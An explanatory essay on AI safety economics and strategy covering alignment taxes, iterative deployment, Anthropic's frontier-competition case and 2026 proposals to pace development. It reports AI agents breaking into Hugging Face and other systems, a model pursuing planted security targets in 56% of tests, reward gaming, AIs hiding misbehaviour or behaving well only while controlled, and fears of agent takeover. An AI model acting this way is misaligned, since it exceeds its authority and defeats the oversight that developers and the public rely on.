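Companies have an incentive to skimp on safety precautions because these can take time and money or reduce a system's performance. Researchers call this loss a safety tax, or alignment tax. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then a leader of alignment research at OpenAI, describes three kinds. A performance tax makes the model worse at something customers want. A development tax is the cost of the researchers, computing power and human feedback used to make the model safer. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a trained model is safe enough to sell.

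Leike roughly estimated that the development tax for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was between 5% and 20% of GPT-3's development cost. The extra training took about nine months the first time, but OpenAI later had the tools to do it in three.

Leike thought that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be too much, because customers can easily switch to another model. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with more restrictions than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people used the rivals. Leike acknowledged that this is weak evidence, because the products also differed in other ways. Ending competition would reduce the pressure on safety work but not remove it, since a company with no competitors would still lose sales with each day of delay.

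Researchers can reduce the performance that models lose when they are made safer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds artificial examples to a model's ordinary training data, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are simple to use and reduce performance only slightly. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that newer methods had reduced the loss without eliminating it. In one experiment it covers, researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also caused a larger loss of general ability. If the most thorough precautions also reduce performance the most, competition will push companies towards less thorough ones.

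### When customers pay for safety

Companies can also earn money from safety. Askell and colleagues explain that if buyers know how safe a product is, they will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it. A company that plans to stay in business also has to consider its reputation, lawsuits and future regulation. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but we do not see them competing to be the least safe, probably because regulators, courts and customers already make them bear more of the cost of their failures.

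The pressures that push companies to make other products safe are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a neural network by examining it, and even its developers do not fully understand it. Waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor plan if the first serious accident might be irreversible, and many of the victims of such an accident would not be customers. In 2019, there was also little regulation aimed at AI. Gan notes that six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing them to safety controls and audits. But the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

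Ordinary reliability is the easiest kind of safety to sell. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files or invents figures, the customer has a reason to complain and try a competitor, so companies have a strong incentive to fix frequent mistakes that customers notice. They have much less incentive to prevent misuse, where the customer gets what they wanted and somebody else is harmed, or social disruption, which even a perfectly reliable product can cause.

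A more ambitious reply is that nobody could sell an AGI that people believed might destroy them. Employees and the press would object, governments would intervene, and a company that wanted to win the race would have to solve alignment first. This may well be true when the danger is obvious before release. The argument is less reassuring when experts disagree, because a company can then choose to believe the optimists. It also does not cover harm done before release, as when OpenAI's unreleased agents attacked Hugging Face.

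Training on human feedback is the best example of safety work that also helped sales. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Leike regards this as a negative tax, because the better-aligned model was also the better product, although the comparison did not measure the drawbacks of content restrictions. But human feedback can correct only the faults that people notice. Leike expected developers to need other methods once models did work that was too hard for people to evaluate.

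### Safe enough to sell

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that making an AI safe enough to sell could take much less work, and a different kind of work, than making it robustly safe. A well-meaning company could make good profits from an AI it had trained not to behave badly, while leaving a risk of global catastrophe in place. He would also worry even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one, because some of the many companies and governments in the race might not make that effort.

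In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, Karnofsky gives four reasons why an AI that seems safe may not be. One is the "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean because he hid his drug use so well. When developers train an AI to stop misbehaving, it may learn to hide its misbehaviour instead. Another is the "King Lear problem", which resembles Yudkowsky's worry about testing an AI while it is weak. Lear found out what his daughters were really like only after giving up his power, and an AI might likewise behave well only while people control it.

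Customers would discover a concealed or delayed failure too late to switch to a competitor. They would also overlook rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, almost every customer will find it reliable, but at a billion uses a day it would do something dangerous a thousand times a day. If a company spent an extra year fixing the fault, most of its customers would notice the delay but not the improvement in safety.

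## The case for gradual release

A fault too rare for most customers to notice is also very hard to find in a laboratory. But in a widely used product it would soon show up somewhere, and a developer watching for it could fix it. Supporters of gradual release, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, therefore see release as part of safety work.

The best-known statements of this idea are OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) and *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The later one says that OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. A developer who expects that can practise for the moment only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now thinks the first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, it argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes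 safety".

### Four reasons to release early

One of the four claims in OpenAI's position is that real use reveals failures nobody predicted. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". Millions of users also try things that no team of testers would think of.

People and governments also need some experience of AI before they can adapt to it. Legislators can regulate a product more sensibly if they have used it than if they have only read about it. Employers and schools need time to change. OpenAI wanted people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". Sutskever came to favour earlier release for much the same reason.

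OpenAI also considers gradual change safer than sudden change. If each system is only slightly stronger than the one before, the precautions that worked for one should nearly work for the next. After a large jump, those precautions might fail completely, and the developer might have only one chance to get new ones right.

Finally, moving early is supposed to prevent an overhang, which is unused capacity that could make progress sudden once a delay ends. Suppose developers stopped training larger models for five years while chipmakers kept improving their chips. When the halt ended, a developer could buy the improved chips and train a model far stronger than any before it, without having studied any models of intermediate strength. Developers who use new computing power as it becomes available take smaller steps.

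These claims do not all support selling AI to the public. Finding failures takes users, but a few thousand outside testers might find most of them. Getting society used to AI takes wide release. Preventing an overhang of computing power doesn't require any release, because a company that trained each model and kept it in-house would use just as many chips. But keeping models in-house would create a gap between what they could do and what the public had seen. If the company then released its latest model, people would have to adapt to several generations of progress at once.

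### Takeoff speed and the value of time

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Its speed is separate from the "timeline", the time until AGI arrives. AGI could arrive soon and then improve slowly, or arrive in 30 years and become a superintelligence within weeks.

Altman wrote in 2023 that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short timeline to AGI and a slow takeoff. A short timeline might make it easier for developers to coordinate, and would leave less spare computing power to speed up the takeoff. A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and society more time to adapt.

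Supporters of Altman's view can accept that a long timeline followed by a slow takeoff would be even safer, but they doubt that it is a realistic option. In 2023, only a handful of companies could afford to train the strongest models, and most of their leaders took the risks seriously. If AGI took another 20 years, many more companies and governments might be able to build it, and some of them would refuse to slow down at the critical moment.

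In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) tried to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning from debates he had heard, without asking the company. The argument assumes that time for safety research is more valuable close to AGI than it is now. Researchers who studied industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about controlling advanced AI. In 2023, researchers could study how to stop a language model from saying bad words, but not how to stop an AGI from inventing superweapons, because no AI could do that yet. A careful company with a two-year lead over its rivals should therefore save that lead until dangerous systems are close, then spend the two years on safety.

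Alexander also applies the argument about computing power to algorithms. People could probably cope with an AI with an IQ of 200, and might even get its help with safety research, but they might not cope with one with an IQ of 1,000, so they would want as long as possible between the two. If researchers have already found the best algorithms when AI reaches the first level, it can improve only by getting more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. If easy improvements remain undiscovered, the AI might find them itself and become much smarter without anyone noticing. On this view, doing a lot of AI research early removes an overhang of undiscovered algorithms.

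A third version of the argument is that gradual release may bring warnings earlier. At some point an AI may do something frightening but limited, such as killing a few people with a drone, and governments may respond. It would be better for this to happen five years before a dangerous superintelligence arrives than five months before.

All three versions propose giving up time before AGI to gain time between AGI and superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that a cautious approach gives the world ten years until AGI and then one year until superintelligence, while a faster approach gives it six years and then three. The faster approach loses four early years and gains two late ones, so it is better if a late year is worth more than two early ones. But going faster might not slow the takeoff. If there is only an even chance that it would, and the takeoff would otherwise still last one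 year, a late year has to be worth more than four early ones.

No company can simply choose a slow takeoff, since the speed depends largely on the technology. In 2023, OpenAI itself expected that even a transition that began slowly would probably be quick in its final stages. One reason to expect this is AI that does AI research. By September 2026, according to company figures reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked. If AI speeds up its own development, having fewer spare chips may not slow the takeoff by much.

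A company that hurries now to have more time near AGI must slow down when it gets close. If Brockman was right in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI, that reason for hurrying no longer applies.

### Slow release or full speed

Alexander's main objection is that OpenAI's reasoning supports a much slower schedule than OpenAI's own. A company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release one system, then hold back the next until people had adjusted to the first and safety researchers had learned all they could from it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Nobody thought society had adapted to any of these, or that researchers had more than begun to study them.

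Alexander argued that even harmless products can do damage because they "burn timeline", leaving less time for safety research. He gave the example of users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who moved their estimate for the arrival of superintelligence from around 2043 to 2031 after the advances of 2022. He suspected that they had overreacted, but if they were right, safety researchers had lost 12 of their 20 years. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, and carries on as usual until then.

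He also doubted that speeding up AI development early would leave more time for safety work later. That works only if the careful company gets a lead and keeps it. But Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small companies soon matched its image generator. Safety researchers told him that existing models already gave them plenty to work on. One thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The plan also requires companies to become cautious after years of racing, just as their products become most valuable.

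Another weakness of the overhang argument is that it leaves out the effect of release on the supply of computing power. Popular AI products bring in revenue and investment, and companies spend much of that money on more chips. Release may therefore leave fewer chips idle but greatly increase the number that exist. The argument is stronger against a halt that covers only training, because chips would keep improving and accumulating. A halt that also restricted the production of advanced chips would leave a much smaller overhang, if governments could enforce it.

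### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives its individual author's views on OpenAI's 2025 page. It objects most strongly to the principle of "embracing uncertainty". OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to learn by releasing systems. The author thinks that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without that result, and that scientists have no duty to run an experiment they think is likely to kill everyone.

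OpenAI could answer that it experiments on weaker systems, which cannot kill everyone, to prepare for stronger ones. This is a good answer as long as it knows roughly where the danger begins. But in 2025 OpenAI also hoped to use increasingly intelligent AI to help solve alignment, and admitted that this was "not yet proven". The MIRI essay points out that nobody knows how capable an AI must be to solve alignment or to cause a catastrophe. If AI can cause a catastrophe before it can solve alignment, a developer could build a dangerous system while still hoping for one that solves the problem. The essay argues that a company that thinks its product could cause extinction is responsible for showing that it won't, and that critics don't have to prove that it will.

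The MIRI author also objects to the word "continuous". Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend suggested by past data, and a predictable trend can be extremely fast. OpenAI expected the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. The MIRI author took this to mean centuries of change in a few years, which goes a little beyond what OpenAI wrote, since OpenAI did not predict when the change would be complete. The objection is still a good one, because iterative deployment needs enough time between steps for people to notice and fix problems, and continuous progress does not guarantee that.

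### Whether release starts a race

OpenAI described its release of ChatGPT as a Rorschach test, because people who expected AI to advance in sudden jumps thought the release was bad for safety, while people who expected steady progress thought it was a chance to learn. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, replied that the release was a "starting gun" for a huge increase in the use of AI and in spending on it, and that it brought OpenAI a great deal of capital and helped turn it into a product company. He argued that these were its main effects and that they had little to do with the disagreement OpenAI described.

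If this is right, a release can use up the time it was meant to provide. Researchers learn from the product, but so do rivals, who can also train their own models on its outputs. A company that always releases its models as soon as they are ready also encourages others to do the same. OpenAI conceded part of this in 2023, when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the downsides that might make it change its plans.

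The date of ChatGPT's release is important by OpenAI's own reasoning, because a few extra months of safety research might be valuable. This applies even if another company would soon have released something similar, as defenders of the release often argue. It is hard to say how much time was lost, because nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT.

Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment of the models of early 2025, with proper precautions. He thought it worked well only when developers also used it to learn when to stop. He also thought companies could reasonably be bolder when they kept control of a model than when they published its weights, because keeping control gave them better options if something went wrong.

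### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's clearest early act of caution was its staged release of GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It published only a smaller version at first because it worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It then released larger versions, ending with the full model that November, and the widespread abuse it had feared did not occur.

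In 2025, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the "outsized caution" that came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had appreciated the caution, given what people knew at the time.

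Brundage's argument is stronger. OpenAI released a weak version, watched what happened and then released stronger ones, the same approach it now recommends. The harmless outcome does not show that the caution was a mistake, any more than a winter without a fire shows that insurance was a waste of money. Mowshowitz points out that the alternative was to publish the full model's weights immediately, and nobody could have taken them back. A nine-month delay was a minor drawback by comparison.

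OpenAI could fairly reply that treating every new model like GPT-2 would be wrong, since each delay has some downside and most models turn out not to be dangerous. But if developers learn from GPT-2 that early caution looks silly, they may wait for visible harm before they hold anything back. Mowshowitz worries that when abilities grow exponentially, a developer who won't risk acting too early will act too late.

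### Whether early failures resemble later ones

Iterative deployment works if early failures are small, recoverable, and similar to the failures of later systems. The chatbots of 2023 met the first two conditions. Bing's chatbot, for example, threatened some of its users, but nobody was hurt.

The failures of 2026 were larger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They also got into other companies and government systems, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report. OpenAI could still contain the damage, but the margin for error was shrinking. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that "failures of alignment and control can have more serious effects" as models take on more consequential work.

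Whether early failures resemble later ones is the hardest condition to check, because nobody has seen the later ones. The aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face is an example of how a lesson can carry over. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the attack, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the newer model, never did.

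This is a real improvement, but the test covers a kind of failure OpenAI already knew about. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky worry about AIs that behave well only until they are powerful enough that they no longer have to, and a test based on an earlier accident might not detect that. Mowshowitz expects existing safety methods to stop working at certain points as AIs become more capable, and thinks the same gains in capability are likely to make the resulting failures more dangerous. OpenAI has admitted that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

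The attack is also hard to use as evidence for the benefits of release, because the models involved were unreleased. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that they were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure the full cyber risk. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products would have prevented the attack. If so, customers would never have discovered the problem, however many used the models.

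### What OpenAI said in late 2026

Altman defended the doctrine after the attack. According to 凤凰网, he told a conference on 18 November that the break-ins were part of a learning process and that the only known way to make AI safe was to face reality. *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) summarises an interview from the month before, in which he wanted strong action against catastrophic risks but would not try to prevent every scam and hack, because he expected people to do far more good than bad with AI. That position is reasonable for ordinary misuse, but it does not help with a system whose first serious failure might be catastrophic.

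OpenAI had become more willing to delay development. In August it paused some of its work on Astra, a model it judged could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI had also stopped certain training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and held back some larger training runs for longer.

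Astra's phased release began on 3 September with businesses, to give them time to fix their vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A small group of testers got its most advanced cyber abilities first. This is closer to the schedule Alexander wanted, although a pause of a few weeks is still far shorter than the time a society needs to adapt.

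Three days after the release began, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Pachocki expected AI to be improving itself within a few years, thought nobody was prepared for the consequences, and said that OpenAI would, if necessary, hold back further scaling on its own. In November, Altman also called the race between companies "a bad thing" and said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted", as quoted by Katz (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

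OpenAI was also asking for more evidence before release. In 2023, it called for independent audits of new systems before companies released them. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Keeping models in the laboratory was not safe enough by itself. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the attack had shown that isolated computers alone could not contain highly capable models.

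The biggest change was in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an aspiration because AI behaves in new and complex ways at each new level of ability, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as the aviation and nuclear industries. The same difficulty affects iterative deployment, because developers can learn less about a model from its predecessor when more of its behaviour is new.

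## The case for competing at the frontier in order to make AI safer

If developers can learn only so much about a new model from its predecessors, safety researchers need to study the newest models. This is a major reason Anthropic gives for its own existence. Its founders feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they started a company that builds and sells some of the strongest AI in the world. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and later essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defend that choice in four steps. First, powerful AI is coming whether or not careful people build it. Second, safety research needs the strongest models. Third, those models are so expensive that a company needs revenue to pay for them. Fourth, a careful company near the frontier can raise the standards of its industry and influence the law.

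### Why safety researchers want the strongest models

In 2023, Anthropic expected rapid progress because developers could predictably make AI more capable just by training larger models on more data. It said it might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to prepare for the future it expected.

Anthropic gave four reasons for working on the largest models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which an AI judges a model's answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Anthropic added that researchers cannot do this work through a rival's programming interface, because they need to look inside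 a model and experiment with its training.

The case for competing at the frontier applies to only part of safety research. Anthropic's early work on interpretability, which tries to find out how a neural network produces its answers, succeeded on small language models. To study deception, the company planned to train deceptive tendencies into models too weak to be dangerous, and ruled out doing so with models capable of serious harm.

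Amodei later played down what researchers could have learned from the models of 2023. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says that slowing down then to fix their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". If those models were too weak to justify a pause, studying them was not much of a reason to be at the frontier either. He could answer that a company needs years to gather the staff, computers and experience to reach the frontier, so it has to start before the models are worth studying. That is fair, but it means that Anthropic spent its early years partly on securing a position for later.

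OpenAI's history gives the argument better support. Pachocki points out that both training on human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) were closely tied to general progress in AI. Nobody could have developed chain-of-thought monitoring without models that reason in words.

Even so, researchers may not have to work for a company that builds frontier models in order to study them. Since September 2026, Anthropic has promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models and training processes. If this works, independent researchers can do their work inside an existing company. Somebody still has to build the models, but the need for access becomes a weaker reason to add another competitor.

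### The Claude that Anthropic held back

The argument that a frontier lab needs revenue depends on the price of computing power. Pachocki writes that OpenAI realised around 2017 that it needed far more computing power than it had planned for, and saw getting it as the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. Selling products is one way to pay for it, but investors can pay instead, as they have for Safe Superintelligence. Public money was also a realistic alternative in 2023, because by Anthropic's account training the best models still cost far less than the Large Hadron Collider.

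Amodei's second reason for selling AI was to show that a company could build it carefully and still succeed commercially. If a careful company went bankrupt, its rivals would conclude that they couldn't do both.

Anthropic once kept a strong model off the market. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". By March 2023, it had begun to deploy Claude. It said this was because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed.

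The decision shows that a company can do safety research on a frontier model before selling it. It probably also made Anthropic miss a chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. But it did not prevent the commercial race, which began when OpenAI released its own chatbot.

Anthropic's explanation suggests that a company should release a model when it adds little to what the public can already use. A company in second place can follow that rule, but the leader cannot, because each of its best models advances the public frontier. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early staff and investors the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as advances on the frontier. In its 2023 document, Anthropic said only that it aimed to be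 "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which is vaguer than the alleged promise.

### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", the effect he hopes to have on other companies. Anthropic publishes safety methods that rivals can copy, and its good practices attract talented people whom rivals also want to hire. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

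In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates tailor their praise to what they think Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that the "top" is still far too low. Getting every company to adopt the best existing precautions does not make superintelligence safe if even those are inadequate.

Embedded evaluators are a recent example of what Amodei has in mind. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI announced its own programme in November. But OpenAI had other reasons to act, including the attack on Hugging Face and the White House accord, which advocated similar steps. It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced its decision.

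Amodei also wants to influence the law. In June 2026, he argued that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of using strict rules to lock in his company's dominance. In November, he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (in which AI builds its own successors), and pacing of the frontier. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wanted most federal rules to leave states free to go further, and opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Those last two positions would be strange for a company that wanted only to protect itself, though large companies can usually afford strict rules more easily than small ones.

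### If the careful company stayed out

The first step in the case is often put as "if we don't build it, someone worse will". If a careful company stays out of the race, the race continues without its safety research and its influence on competitors. On this view, the right comparison is between a world with the careful company and the same world without it, because someone will build AGI either way.

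Suppose, with invented figures, that several careless companies are racing to build AGI and that the winner's system would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A careful company joins the race with a 30% chance of winning, and its system would have only a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If the other companies carry on as before, the overall risk falls to 17%. If the extra competition makes them hurry and the risk from their systems rises to 25%, the overall risk rises to 20.5%. If they copy the newcomer's precautions and the risk from their systems falls to 15%, the overall risk falls to 13.5%. Because the careful company will probably lose, its effect on its rivals matters more than the safety of its own system.

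Amodei accepts that this effect can be harmful. He writes that a race to the top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But we cannot tell from that record how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. The models of racing described earlier usually predict that another competitor makes a race more dangerous, though they leave out any influence that competitor has by example.

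Amodei also says that a company can influence others without being in the lead, though less strongly. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason not to lead, since a company in second place would put less pressure on its rivals and still set an example.

Andy Matuschak, in notes on *Core views*, complained that it did not discuss either how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories or what incentives Anthropic's founders, funders and staff had to speed up. Amodei's later essays answer the first complaint better than the second. Any developer can argue that someone worse will build AGI if it doesn't, whether or not it is more careful than its rivals. When several developers argue this, each one's decision to build gives the others more evidence that AGI is coming anyway.

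### The same argument about China

A law or an agreement could in principle bind every American company, which would weaken the argument as it applies within the United States. The argument about China is harder to answer, because no American law can stop a Chinese laboratory. In its 2025 statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic wrote of "the need for democracies to keep the lead". Amodei, quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, worries about China because its government is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state". Such a government might use powerful AI to make its rule permanent.

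Amodei once set out an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and deny its adversaries the hardware to keep up. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and share AI's benefits with countries that joined. Eventually, its adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than fighting.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars*, replied that this would be a "suicide race". If nobody knows how to control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either builds it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race at least does better than the loser. Tegmark thought a Western push for AGI would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would cut corners on safety. He observed that Amodei also takes the danger of losing control seriously, and merely predicts that it won't happen to people who follow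 his strategy.

They disagree mainly about that prediction. It would matter a great deal who won if the winner could probably control its AGI, but a lead of a year or two would be useless if it probably could not. A person's values also matter, as a reader who replied to Tegmark suggested. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is likely and nearly as bad as extinction may accept some risk of losing control to prevent it.

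Tegmark's argument shows that mutual restraint is better than a race, but not how to achieve it. He proposed that each country adopt safety standards for its own sake, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that people can control, while AGI would have to wait until someone could show it was safe. The US and China would then have a common interest in pressing other countries to follow. The two governments wouldn't need to trust each other at the start, but both would need to believe that an uncontrolled AGI would hurt them even if their own country built it first.

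By late 2026, Amodei had moved some way towards this view. He still opposed letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and still wanted export controls on chips. But he wanted the US to seek agreement with China on AI safety and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, thought the American lead was large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

### Leaders ask for a slower race

Anthropic had already changed its tone in June 2026, when Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. It said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Semafor, *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*). It would not pause alone, because it thought that would only change who led the field (Quartz, 2026). All the leading laboratories would have to take part and be able to prove that they had. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded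 that both the US and China would have to join.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*). Another critic, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, suggested in a remark Willison quoted that the laboratory with the best model could let everyone else use it but stop using it for its own frontier research. Howard thought this would stop the frontier from advancing, but it probably wouldn't, since rivals could use the model to overtake its owner. Still, a leading laboratory could do this without waiting for an agreement.

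In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, AI company employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune (2026). Altman also said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

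Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. He did not want them to stop training. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

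| Step | What it involves | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside each company, check its safety commitments and report incidents | Anthropic commits to this alone, and asks governments to require it of others |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Some forms need government support, because the law makes them difficult |
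| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones | Only as far as possible, given how hard it is to verify compliance |

Slowing the whole field depended on other people, so Anthropic's unconditional promise was to allow inspections. Amodei thought that one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination would let companies take that time without losing their commercial position. In November, he still called a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

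Pachocki had gone further in one respect six days before Amodei's first essay. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce. But he also saw a strong argument for continuing, since defending against dangerous AI built by others would require powerful, aligned AI.

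### A limit based on perplexity

In November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) suggested that companies could measure a common limit by tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it gives the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, and a lower number means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every actual token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

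The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models scored about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5 and began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he did not know what they would be. He also expected existing alignment checks to get worse.

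He therefore proposed limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. The industry would have to agree on a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, before crossing the first limit, and could then set another limit. Unlike a rule about sales, these limits would also apply to models a company never released.

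But companies' scores are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Measuring loss per character would correct for this. The companies would still need a common test, because each uses its own private code, as Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan noted in a reply on 4 December.

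Kaplan's stronger objection was that a limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from later training. Since reinforcement learning also teaches models to game their rewards, companies could stay under the limit and still build more dangerous systems. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover this later training, and outsiders would have to check them. Kaplan's reply included embedded evaluators, but OpenAI's November proposals named no outside verifier.

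### What should make a participant stop

In a 2023 document, Anthropic said alignment might be fairly easy, difficult but solvable with enough work, or practically impossible. If it were practically impossible, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence, warn others and help prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. In a slightly less hopeless case, the company might support a halt while research continued. Anthropic said it should act as though it might be in one of these pessimistic situations until it had good evidence otherwise.

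It named no test result that would settle the matter, and explained that this would be hard because the signs might be sudden and difficult to spot, and a hopeless situation might look like an easy one until very powerful AI existed. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise relies on the judgement of people whose company, reputation and wealth depend on continuing to build AI.

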